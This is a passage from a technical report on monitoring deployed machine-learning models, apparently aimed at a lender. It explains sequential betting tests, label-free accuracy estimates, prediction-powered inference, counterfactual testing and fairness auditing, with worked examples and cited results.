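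A higher threshold delays false alarms but also delays real ones. *KAISEN* (2026) measured both effects for medical risk models. Raising the threshold from four to eight standard deviations lengthened the average wait for a false alarm from 10 batches of patients to 52. But a degraded model scored about 3,400 patients before an alarm, up from 1,800, and the monitor missed the problem in 10 of 48 runs, up from 7. The patient figures leave out the missed runs, so they understate how much the higher threshold delays detection.

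A sequential test is designed to account for repeated checks. The strongest kind, called anytime-valid, keeps its limit on false alarms however often the operator checks and whenever they stop. It can be understood as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

1. The lender starts with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. When a case's label arrives, software computes a p-value, roughly the share of cases that the model predicted at least as badly as this one. If nothing has changed, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.
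3. Before seeing each p-value, the lender bets its whole stake. One possible bet multiplies the stake by $1.5 - p$, which is 1.4 if $p$ is 0.1 and 0.6 if $p$ is 0.9. The average is 1 when nothing has changed, so the bet is fair.
4. If the model gets worse, low p-values become common and the stake grows. Nine in a row at 0.1 would raise it to $1.4^9$, or about 20.7.

If $h_i$ is the bet on case $i$, the stake after $t$ cases is the product of all the returns so far, and a result known as Ville's inequality limits how often it can grow large by luck:

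$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} h_i(p_i) \qquad\qquad P(M_t \ge c \text{ for any } t) \le \frac{1}{c}$$

If the stake had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, a gambler could stop at that point and make a profit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. An alarm set at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely. Because the stake carries over from day to day, many slightly bad cases can add up to an alarm even if no single day looks unusual.

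### WATCH

A basic betting test reacts to any change in the data, harmful or not. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that tolerates mild covariate shift. The method runs a second betting test on the inputs alone. When that test detects a shift, the method gives more weight to the old cases that resemble the new ones. If young applicants are now twice as common, each old case from a young applicant counts about twice as much. The main test then compares the model's new errors with the errors expected on the new mix of inputs.

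An alarm from the main test means that the relation between inputs and labels has changed (concept shift), or that the inputs have changed too much for reweighting to work. The second test helps to tell these apart, because an alarm from the main test alone suggests concept shift.

In an experiment with medical spending data, researchers introduced a harmless change in the mix of people. The ordinary betting test raised needless alarms, while WATCH adapted and raised none on average. The model's prediction ranges still contained the right answer at least 90% of the time, as intended. In tests of harmful concept shift on three datasets, WATCH raised an alarm after an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases. A method with a comparable guarantee that tracked errors directly needed 537, 603 and 803. The ordinary betting test was about as fast as WATCH, so the benefit of reweighting was fewer needless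 alarms.

WATCH needs labels for its main test, and its guarantee assumes that the estimated weights are correct. The original proof also left out the condition that new cases may depend on which cases came before them, but not on the order of those earlier cases. Prinster and colleagues found the gap while using Claude Opus 5 to review the theory, and published a correction. The condition holds in the setting they tested, so the experimental results remain valid.

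### PITMonitor

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) applies betting to models that assign probabilities to a range of outcomes. For each case, PITMonitor records where the actual outcome fell within the predicted distribution. If a model predicts a borrower's income next year and the true figure is at the 90th percentile of the predicted distribution, PITMonitor records 0.9. The test checks whether the pattern of these records changes over time, so a model that has always been overconfident in the same way does not set off an alarm.

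Since nobody knows when a change will begin, PITMonitor spreads its initial stake over all possible starting times. If $e_t$ is the return on the bet at time $t$, the stake follows

$$M_t = e_t\,(M_{t-1} + w_t) \qquad\qquad w_t = \frac{1}{t(t+1)}$$

The amounts $w_t$ add up to 1, and each one pays for a new series of bets that earlier losses cannot touch.

Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 artificial data streams for each of three kinds of change. Each stream had 2,500 cases before the change and 2,500 after. PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams, within the target of at most 5%, and detected the change in the other 96.2%, but sometimes slowly. ADWIN, an older detector that compares recent errors with earlier ones, was faster.

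| Change | Average delay, PITMonitor | Average delay, ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting all inputs | 77 cases | 27 cases |
| Gradual, affecting all inputs | 189 cases | 27 cases |
| Starting in some inputs and spreading | 1,919 cases | 115 cases |

ADWIN also had fewer false alarms in this test, at 0.9%, so it was the better detector here on both measures. However, it has no limit on false alarms over an indefinite period, whereas PITMonitor's 5% limit holds however long it runs. Four of the other detectors raised false alarms in over 90% of streams at their default settings.

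PITMonitor's guarantee assumes that cases are independent and that the pattern of records is stable until a real change occurs, so seasonal variation could cause extra false alarms. PITMonitor can also miss a change that follows a very long stable period. Its alarm does not show whether the model has got worse or better, though Farran explains that an operator can usually tell by looking at the records afterwards.

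The wait for labels would matter far more to the lender than the difference between these methods. The lender makes about 165 loans a day, so 189 cases would take little more than a day to accumulate, but their labels take a year to arrive. A betting test that uses only the applications could start immediately, but it would check only whether the applications had changed.

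## How well can errors be measured when few correct answers are known?

Suppose the lender's default rate rises from 5% to 6%. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the old and new rates, the number of loans the lender needs in each period to detect the rise reliably is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\right]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Here $n$ is about 8,150. The lender makes 5,000 loans a month, so it reaches that number in seven weeks, but it must then wait 12 months for the last outcomes.

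If several years of loans have established the old rate precisely, the new period needs only about 3,900 loans instead of 8,150. Smaller changes are much harder to detect, because halving the rise roughly quadruples the number of loans needed. Detecting a rise from 5% to 5.5% takes about 31,200 loans in each period. Changes in small groups are also hard to detect, because a group that receives only 300 loans a month would need 27 months to reach 8,150.

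Some faults are so rare that a sample contains none. Suppose a language model drafts the lender's refusal letters, and staff check 300 randomly chosen letters without finding a wrong reason. If a share $p$ of all letters give a wrong reason, the chance of finding none in the sample is $(1-p)^{300}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 1%. The rule of three generalizes this result. After $n$ cases without a fault, the 95% upper limit on the fault rate is about $3/n$. The lender sends 5,000 refusals a month, so the sample is compatible with 50 wrong letters a month. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, staff would have to check 30,000 letters, or six months of refusals, and find no faults. The rule assumes that staff notice every fault. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to $6/n$.

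### Why inputs alone cannot reveal accuracy

Inputs are plentiful and arrive at once, but accuracy cannot in general be estimated from them without an assumption about the kind of shift, as Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even someone who knew the old inputs and labels and the new inputs perfectly could work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if a further assumption left a single possible relation between the new inputs and their labels.

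A hypothetical loan model with one input shows why. In the reference period, 20% of borrowers default. The input is a warning sign, such as a recently missed bill, that appears in 80% of defaulters and 20% of other borrowers.

| | Warning sign | No warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 16% | 4% |
| Repays | 16% | 64% |

The model predicts default whenever it sees the sign. It is wrong about the 16% of applicants who have the sign but repay and the 4% who default without it, so its error rate is 20%. The share of applications with the sign then rises from 32% to 50%.

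Under covariate shift, the chance of default given the sign stays the same, so half of the people with the sign still default, as do 5.9% of the people without it (4 out of 68). The error rate and the default rate are then both 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.059, or about 28%.

Under label shift, the sign still appears in 80% of defaulters' applications and 20% of repayers'. It can reach 50% of all applications only if half of all borrowers now default, since 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The model still misclassifies 20% of each group, so its overall error rate stays at 20%. The lower error rate comes with far more defaults, which is a reason not to monitor accuracy alone.

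Both explanations produce the same applications, so no amount of unlabelled data can show which is correct. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two overlapping bell curves. The two assumptions in their example imply different error rates for every classifier, so a method that estimates the error rate correctly under one assumption must get it wrong under the other.

The lender can settle the question with a few labels. Among 50 randomly chosen borrowers, it should expect about 14 defaults under covariate shift and 25 under label shift. If it chose label shift when it saw 20 or more defaults and covariate shift otherwise, it would be right about 95% of the time, assuming one of the two explanations is true. But a lender that refused everyone with the sign would never get these labels.

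### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer, and the simplest label-free estimate of accuracy is the average of these probabilities. It is usually too high, because modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method that Garg and colleagues propose, counts how many cases fall below a certain level of confidence instead. Let $s(x)$ be the model's confidence on input $x$, and let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be shares of the reference data and the new data. The method picks a threshold $t$ on labelled reference data and then applies it to the new data:

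$$P_0\big(s(x) < t\big) = \text{error}_0 \qquad\qquad \widehat{\text{error}}_1 = P_1\big(s(x) < t\big)$$

Suppose the lender's document classifier gets 80 of 1,000 labelled documents wrong. The lender chooses the threshold $t$ so that 80 of those documents have confidence below it, say at 0.71. If 13% of this month's documents fall below 0.71, the estimated error rate is 13%. The documents below the threshold need not be the ones the model gets wrong, as long as the totals match.

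The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy for image classifiers in Garg and colleagues' tests. The researchers first adjusted the confidence scores using labelled reference data. "New kinds" means that the test pictures showed varieties of the same classes that were missing from training. For example, a model that learned "dog" from terriers and spaniels might be tested on huskies.

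| Test images | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes, newly collected or drawn | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC was clearly the better method, and it was good enough to use on the first set. On the last set, a model with an estimated accuracy of 80% could easily have an actual accuracy of 62%. An operator without labels may not know which row applies, and new kinds of input are among the most important things for a monitor to catch.

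ATC must also fail wherever the impossibility result applies. In the loan example, it would give a single estimate for the applications with the more common warning sign, although the true error could be 20% or 28%. Like any estimate based on inputs alone, it misses concept shift when the inputs stay the same.

Classes of unequal size cause a more ordinary problem. A model that predicted repayment for everyone would be 95% accurate on the lender's loans and find no defaulters. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, explain that models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so a single correction can make the overall estimate right while leaving the estimate for each class wrong. Their tool, MOVAL, fits a separate correction for each class and combines several measures of confidence,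 which also lets it estimate sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model finds. Across 6,572 test settings, its estimation error was 43% lower than that of the best earlier methods on real-world classification tasks and more than 50% lower on tasks that outline regions of an image. The tests mainly covered changes in how images were taken, such as different scanners, so the gains may not carry over to changes in what the labels mean.

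### Watching for disagreement between models

Another label-free approach looks for cases where equally good models give different answers. Many versions of a model can fit the same training data, and they mostly agree on inputs that resemble those data. On unfamiliar inputs the training data constrain them less, so they may diverge. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turn this into a monitor called D3M, which works in three steps:

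1. During training, the last layer of the network learns a range of plausible outputs for each case instead of a single one. Software can draw from this range to imitate many slightly different models. The average of the range gives the prediction that people actually use.
2. Before release, software takes a batch of held-out reference cases, without their labels, and measures how often each imitation disagrees with the main prediction. It records the highest rate and repeats the process for many batches.
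3. After release, it does the same with a batch of new cases, and raises an alarm if the highest rate of disagreement exceeds, say, 90% of the recorded values.

For a batch of $m$ cases and $K$ imitations, where $\hat{y}_i^{(k)}$ is imitation $k$'s answer on case $i$ and $\bar{y}_i$ the main prediction, the statistic is

$$\phi = \max_{k \le K}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_i^{(k)} \ne \bar{y}_i\}$$

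Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where the model was known to do worse on the new data. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm, with false alarms held to 10% per batch.

| New data | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Newly collected small photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

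The drop from 38% to 25% in the first row is probably noise, since results on the heart data varied widely over ten runs. Detectron, an older disagreement method, did better in six of the nine comparisons, but it needs the original training data and retrains a model during monitoring. D3M avoids both, which matters to a hospital that may not keep patient records on the device running the model. The allowed false alarm rate is also high, at about three a month for an operator who checks one batch a day.

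The hospital results are more encouraging because they include a harmless change. A model trained on records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days kept nearly all its accuracy in later years. D3M raised few alarms in that test, while some other detectors raised many. When the researchers trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients of other ages, its performance fell, and D3M and the other methods all detected the change.

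D3M's mathematical guarantees apply to an idealised version that can search every model that fits the training data well. They also assume two possible answers and that the right answer for a given input has not changed. With enough training data, the idealised version keeps false alarms close to the chosen level. It also reliably detects a harmful shift if the batch is large enough and the highest possible disagreement is greater on the new data than on the old.

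That condition can fail if the main model is weak, because its rivals may already disagree with it so much on old data that new data do not increase the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in this case the chance of detection stays about as low as the chance of a false alarm, whatever the sample size. A more accurate main model makes this failure less likely, but D3M still misses the same concept shifts as ATC.

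### Correcting many predictions with a few labels

With a modest number of current labels, the lender does not need to assume what kind of shift has occurred. It could average those labels alone, but it can often get a better estimate by combining them with a large number of machine predictions.

Suppose an AI judge, a language model instructed to grade another model's outputs, checks 10,000 answers from the lender's chatbot and marks 8% as wrong. Staff then check another 200 randomly chosen answers and find 24 wrong, or 12%. The judge marks only 14 of the same 200 as wrong, or 7%. Its figure for these answers is 5 points too low, so the lender adds 5 points to the 8% and estimates an error rate of 13%.

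Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the general method. If $f(x)$ is the prediction for a case and $y$ its label, with $N$ unlabelled and $n$ labelled cases, the estimate of the average label is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)$$

The first term is the average prediction and the second is the average error on the labelled cases. The method makes no assumption about how good the predictions are. A judge that missed half of all wrong answers would lower the first term and raise the second by the same amount, on average. The method does need a random sample of labelled cases from the same period and population as the rest, and the labels must be correct.

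Good predictions make the estimate more precise. Its variance is roughly

$$\frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(y - f)}{n}$$

and with 10,000 graded answers the first part is tiny. Suppose that in the sample of 200 the judge missed 12 wrong answers and wrongly marked 2 good ones. The corrected estimate then has a 95% margin of about 3.6 points, compared with 4.5 points for the staff's labels alone. To get the same precision without the judge, staff would have to check about 300 answers instead of 200.

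So the saving is modest, and it depends on how closely predictions correlate with labels. If $\rho$ is that correlation and unlabelled cases are unlimited, a well-tuned version of the method makes each label worth $1/(1-\rho^2)$ ordinary labels. That is 1.25 when $\rho^2$ is 0.2, and 10 when it is 0.9. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated smaller studies, with 1,000 items and between 15 and 200 human labels. The judge made each label worth less than 1.25 ordinary labels for every type of data when $\rho^2$ was below about 0.2, and more than 1.25 for every type at about 0.4, the level the paper recommends aiming for. In the chatbot example $\rho^2$ is 0.39.

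An operator can do this calculation before paying for labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives how many labels are needed to detect a given effect, and its formulas reduce to the standard ones when the predictions are uninformative. Credit scoring is close to this case, because a score can rank borrowers well and still be a poor predictor of which individuals will default. If $\rho^2$ were 0.05, the lender would still need about 7,700 of the 8,150 labels in the first calculation and would wait just as long for them.

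### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, apply the same correction at every step of a continuing monitor. A second model supplies guesses for the missing labels. Let $\tilde{R}_U$ be the monitored model's average loss on the unlabelled cases when these guesses count as correct, $\tilde{R}_L$ the same thing on the labelled cases, and $R_L$ its average loss on the labelled cases with their true labels. The estimate for the step is

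$$\hat{R} = \eta\,\tilde{R}_U + \left(R_L - \eta\,\tilde{R}_L\right)$$

The number $\eta$ controls how much the monitor relies on the guesses. When $\eta$ is zero, the monitor uses only true labels. The monitor sets $\eta$ from earlier steps, raising it when the guessed and true losses have moved together.

The monitor averages these estimates over all steps so far and calculates a lower bound on the true average. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the loss in the reference period plus a margin the operator will tolerate. As with the betting tests, the limit on false alarms holds however long the monitor runs. It also holds even if the guesses are poor.

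Each step of the experiments had one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. In the first experiment, the researchers monitored an image classifier while gradually adding noise to the pictures. In the second, they monitored a small language model that began to receive harder questions at step 200. The table gives approximate average times.

| Event | Images | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| True average loss passes the limit | Step 600 | Step 280 |
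| Alarm using labels and guesses | Step 760 | Step 500 |
| Alarm using labels only | Step 800 | Step 530 |

Guesses shortened the delay by 20% on images and 12% on questions, which saved 30 to 40 labels at one label per step. A third monitor, which used no current labels, never raised an alarm in the image test. These figures come from a lenient setting that allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run. A stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

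Better guesses helped more. On the question task, the alarm came at about step 509 with guesses from a small model and at step 450 with guesses from GPT-4.1. With the small model and $\eta$ fixed at 1, it came at step 528, which was almost no improvement on using labels alone. Zhang and colleagues explain that guesses can make the estimate less variable, but they also widen the range of values it can take, and the bounds have to allow for that. The monitor works better without guesses if they are poor.

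The running average reacts slowly when a system has a long good record. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 30%. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the true running average passes the 15% limit only after another 333 steps, and statistical uncertainty may delay detection further. The monitor is therefore better at detecting lasting deterioration than short failures.

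It also needs at least one new label at each step. The lender can get these for its chatbot or document classifier by paying someone to check a few cases a day, but it can't get them for loans that might default next year, because those outcomes aren't known yet.

### Reproducing a change on old data

If no current labels exist, the lender can still test its model on old labelled loans after altering them to resemble today's applications, but it is hard to know what to alter. In the example with the warning sign, a third explanation is that a fault in the web form adds the sign at random to applications that should not have it. The default rate would stay at 20%, but the model would reject many safe borrowers and its error rate would be about 36%. If the lender mistook the fault for a change in the applicants, it would estimate an error rate of only 28%.

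*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates these two sources of change. Its method uses the records that data systems keep about their own operation, such as whether software failed to match a customer to a profile or how old a stored value was.

1. Software compares these records with those from the reference period to find faults. It might find that age is now missing from 60% of cases.
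2. It reproduces each fault on the old labelled data. Here it would delete age from 60% of the old cases and fill the gaps in the way the live system does.
3. It reweights the old cases to match current ones, as WATCH does, but uses only columns that the faults have not affected.
4. It runs the model on the altered cases and compares the answers with the known labels.

The researchers can also undo one fault at a time in this test and use the resulting gain in performance to estimate what repairing that fault would achieve.

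In a test on customers of a music streaming service, the accuracy of the performance estimate depended on why the data had changed. Leest and colleagues estimated the F1 score of a model that predicted which customers would cancel. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cancellations that the model finds with the share of its warnings that are right. Using only reweighted old cases to estimate the score gave an average error of 0.01 when customers' behaviour had changed. When a fault had instead set the activity of half the customers to zero, the error was 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming that performance had not changed.

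The main experiments added artificial faults to real datasets, including loans from the online lender LendingClub issued between 2007 and 2018. This table shows the average error of each estimate, in points out of 100, when the fault was missing data.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 6.7 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Reweight old loans only | 1.8 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Reproduce fault and reweight | 1.5 | 3.4 | 1.2 |

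The combined method gave the best estimates of accuracy and AUROC, but the old F1 figure was closer to the true value than any new estimate. Across the other datasets and faults, combining the two steps usually gave the lowest error. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers created the faults themselves and, in the main experiments, assumed that the operator had identified every one. In another test with four faults at once, the estimates improved as the method identified more of the faults.

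In a 12-week simulation with the streaming data, the method also helped to rank repairs. In week 6, a failure to match customers to their profiles affected many cases, but fixing it would have helped little. A changed code for payment types did more damage. In week 12, replacing out-of-date activity data would have lowered the F1 score.

The method missed a failure in the same simulation. In week 8 the model's performance fell sharply as the cancellation rate nearly doubled from the week before. None of the artificial faults caused the fall, and Leest and colleagues did not establish what did. The fall did not show up in the altered old data, and the labels that revealed it arrived 37 days late.

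## Can bias be detected while a system is in use?

Software can often detect within weeks that a system makes different decisions about different groups, as long as the operator knows who belongs to which group. Checking whether the system makes more mistakes about one group takes much longer, because it requires labels (records of the correct answer), and small groups produce few of them. Neither result shows whether a difference is unfair.

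### Gaps in selection, errors and calibration

Let $A$ be a person's group, either $a$ or $b$. Let $\hat{Y} = 1$ mean that the lender approves the application, and $Y = 1$ that the applicant repays, or would repay if approved. The gap in selection rates is the difference in approval rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

A gap in error rates compares people with the same outcome. One version, which Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, describe as a difference in opportunity for equally qualified people, looks only at applicants who would repay:

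$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a, Y=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b, Y=1)$$

The gap in calibration compares people with the same score $s$:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=a) - P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=b)$$

If 95% of borrowers with a certain score repay in one group and 90% in the other, the same score means different things for the two groups.

The lender can calculate the selection gap the same day because it requires only decisions. The other two measures require outcomes. The lender can check calibration among its borrowers after a year, but the error-rate gap above also depends on applicants it refused, whose outcomes it never sees.

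These measures can conflict when groups differ in how often they repay. Suppose a score sorts applicants into a low-risk class, in which 5% default, and a high-risk class, in which 25% default. Those rates are the same in both groups, so there is no calibration gap. If 80% of group $a$ and 50% of group $b$ are low-risk and the lender approves only low-risk applicants, the selection gap is 30 points. The lender also refuses 16% of the people in group $a$ who would have repaid, and 44% of those in group $b$. It could shrink these gaps by using a different cut-off for each group, but it would refuse some people in group $a$ while approving equally risky people in group $b$. Someone has to decide which gap matters most before software can monitor it.

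### How long a gap takes to show

Suppose that in one month the lender approves 50% of the 9,000 applicants in the larger group and 45% of the 1,000 in the smaller one. The standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{9{,}000} + \frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.0166$$

or about 1.7 percentage points. The 5-point gap is three standard errors, which chance alone would produce in only about 0.3% of months.

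Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. If the larger group had ten times as many applicants, the standard error would still be 1.6 points. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives guidance on how many people an audit needs from each group when the groups differ in size.

Changes in outcomes take far longer to detect. If the default rate rises from 5% to 6% in the smaller group alone, the lender needs data on 8,150 loans to that group to detect the rise. At about 500 a month, making those loans takes over 16 months, and the last outcomes arrive a year later. If the model still predicts 5%, the lender will by then have made about 14,000 loans to the group using scores that understate the risk.

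Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence of bias against them. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates the lowest refusal rate that would be statistically convincing for a group of a given size. For example, if a lender refuses 80% of all applicants, it would refuse every member of a group of 13 by chance 5.5% of the time, so even refusing all of them would not show bias at the 5% significance level.

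Verdicts can also change easily when the gap is near the limit. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) checked whether gaps stayed within 5 percentage points, then changed how the computer carried out the models' arithmetic. Of the 17 verdicts where the 95% interval for the gap included the limit, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did. An operator should therefore report the interval along with the verdict.

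### Why a gap in approvals does not prove unfair treatment

The lender's 5-point gap could come entirely from differences in income. Suppose it approves 60% of higher earners and 30% of lower earners in both groups. If two-thirds of the larger group and half of the smaller one are higher earners, the approval rates are 50% for the larger group and 45% for the smaller one.

Comparing people with the same income would make this gap disappear, but would not settle whether the income rule is fair. Kallus and colleagues explain that US law distinguishes disparate treatment, intentionally treating people differently because of their group, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking policy harms one group more. An income rule that predicted repayment poorly would be hard to defend against a claim of disparate impact.

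The legal weight of such a gap is now in dispute. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission, like other federal agencies, no longer enforces disparate-impact claims. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes an October lawsuit against the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for removing or narrowing three fair-lending protections. Rouzer's organisation represents the plaintiffs.

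Equal approval rates do not prove fairness, since a lender could approve half of each group while turning away the safest applicants in one of them. Changing an applicant's recorded sex and rerunning the model also cannot detect bias if the model never receives that field. The score will stay the same even if the model uses other information in a way that disadvantages women.

### When nobody has recorded the group

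Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, explain that US credit card and car loan companies had to show that their lending was not racially discriminatory, but could not require applicants to state their race. They could ask for voluntary answers to check compliance. The usual substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from surname and address using census data. If $r$ is race, $n$ surname and $g$ place of residence,

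$$P(r \mid n, g) \propto P(r \mid n)\,P(g \mid r)$$

Suppose 40% of people with the applicant's surname belong to group $b$, and members of that group are three times as likely as others to live in the applicant's district. The odds that the applicant belongs to group $b$ then rise from 40:60 to 120:60, a probability of 67%. The formula assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race.

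Using these probabilities to assign each person to a single group can greatly exaggerate a gap between groups. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a wealthy neighbourhood has 70 applicants from group $a$ and 30 from group $b$, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. The lender approves everyone in the wealthy neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for group $a$ and 30% for group $b$. Software that assigns all applicants to the larger group in their neighbourhood would calculate rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 percentage points instead of 40.

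A weighted estimate counts each applicant in the wealthy neighbourhood as 70% a member of group $a$ and 30% a member of group $b$. This gives the correct gap of 40 points, but only because neighbours receive the same treatment whatever their group. If $Z$ is the information used to guess the group, the weighted approval rate for group $u$ differs from the true rate by

$$-\frac{E\big[\text{Cov}(\mathbf{1}\{A=u\}, \hat{Y} \mid Z)\big]}{P(A=u)}$$

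Now suppose the lender approves 80% of group $a$ and 70% of group $b$ in the wealthy neighbourhood, and 30% and 20% in the poor one. The true overall gap is 30 points, but weighting gives about 22. The method understates discrimination between people who live in the same neighbourhood, which is one of the things an auditor most needs to find.

Chen and colleagues used location alone to guess applicants' race in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, then compared the results with those based on the race applicants had reported. Assigning applicants a single race overestimated the gaps between racial groups, and weighting applicants by their probability of belonging to each group underestimated them. Requiring 90% certainty before assigning a race left 63% of applicants unclassified.

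Newer methods still rely on assumptions, but different ones. *ℓBISG* (2026) describes a method called BIRDiE, which assumes that names are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. That is often more plausible than assuming race is unrelated to the outcome once name and place are known, but it would fail if loan officers reacted to the names themselves. The racial and ethnic categories can also be a problem. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024), which covers LinkedIn's use of BISG, acknowledges criticism that BISG's six categories can hide groups with distinct disadvantages.

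### Reporting a range instead of one number

Kallus and colleagues prove that names and addresses generally cannot determine a single gap, and calculate the full range of gaps that fit the data. If a share $p$ of a neighbourhood's applicants get loans and a share $q$ belong to group $a$, the share who are in group $a$ and get loans must lie between

$$\max(0,\; p+q-1) \quad\text{and}\quad \min(p, q)$$

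In the last example, the lender approves 77 of 100 applicants in the wealthy neighbourhood, where 70 applicants belong to group $a$. Between 47 and 70 of those approved must therefore be from group $a$. In the poor neighbourhood, where the lender approves 23 people, between 0 and 23 of them are from group $a$. Group $a$'s overall approval rate is therefore between 47% and 93%. Group $b$ receives the remaining approvals, so the gap could be anywhere from 6 points in favour of group $b$ to 86 points in favour of group $a$.

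Ranges from real data can be just as inconclusive. Kallus and colleagues tried the method on 14,903 mortgage applications, guessing race from county, income or both. Every range contained the true gap, but all were fairly wide and none ruled out a gap of zero. The data lacked surnames, which might have narrowed the ranges. A wide range still gives operators a reason not to rely on a precise figure from the same data.

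### Should operators collect sensitive data?

Asking people which group they belong to would give better estimates, but a record of someone's race, religion or health can do harm. Thieves can leak the record, and an organisation that collected it to check for bias may later use it for something else. Kallus and colleagues cite evidence that patients hesitate to reveal their race because they fear discrimination. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies recommended in January 2026 that organisations process such data to detect bias only where strictly necessary, within a clear scope and with robust safeguards.

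Supporters of collecting this data reply that an operator without it may never notice that its system harms a group. The disability organisation EDF (2026) points out that biased AI can harm disabled people, whom an operator could not identify from surnames and addresses. Refusing to collect the data also does not guarantee privacy, since a lender can still guess people's race, and may guess wrongly.

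A change to the EU's AI Act, in force since July 27, 2026, permits the collection and use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Providers of high-risk systems may do this only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not achieve the same aim effectively, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The digital-rights group EDRi still objects, arguing in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the new law weakens or complicates the safeguards.

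The lender could limit the risk by asking a random fifth of applicants, keeping their answers away from loan officers and reporting only group totals. It would then need five months instead of one to measure the approval gap as precisely. The result could still be wrong if people who decline to answer differ from those who agree.

### Fairness can change after release

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied 1,739,666 operations on US veterans. They trained three models on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They measured each model's performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023, by sex and by race.

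At the start, the models were 9 to 12.5 points more accurate for women than for men. Part of such a gap is expected when one group has fewer complications and the model uses the same cut-off for everyone. Over the ten years, the accuracy gap between the sexes grew in all three models. The pneumonia model's accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for White patients, while racial gaps in the readmission model stayed stable.

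The researchers also tested versions of the models that were automatically recalibrated whenever calibration worsened across all patients. These updates returned the accuracy gap between the sexes to near its original size in the model predicting readmission, partly reduced the gap's growth in the model predicting death, and had no effect on the gap in the model predicting pneumonia. They made the pneumonia model more accurate for both Black and White patients but did not close the gap that had opened between them.

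The gap between two groups can shrink because a model gets worse for one of them. The original pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men and stayed stable for women, which narrowed the gap. Updating the model helped men more than women and left a larger gap. An operator who tracked only the gap would have preferred the deteriorated model, so it is safer to track each group's results as well.

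Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons. Even with this much data, small groups limited the analysis. In the 2013 test data, the 95% interval for the difference between women and men in the share of deaths predicted ran from −22.5 to +21.5 percentage points. The researchers could compare only Black and White patients by race because other groups were too small.

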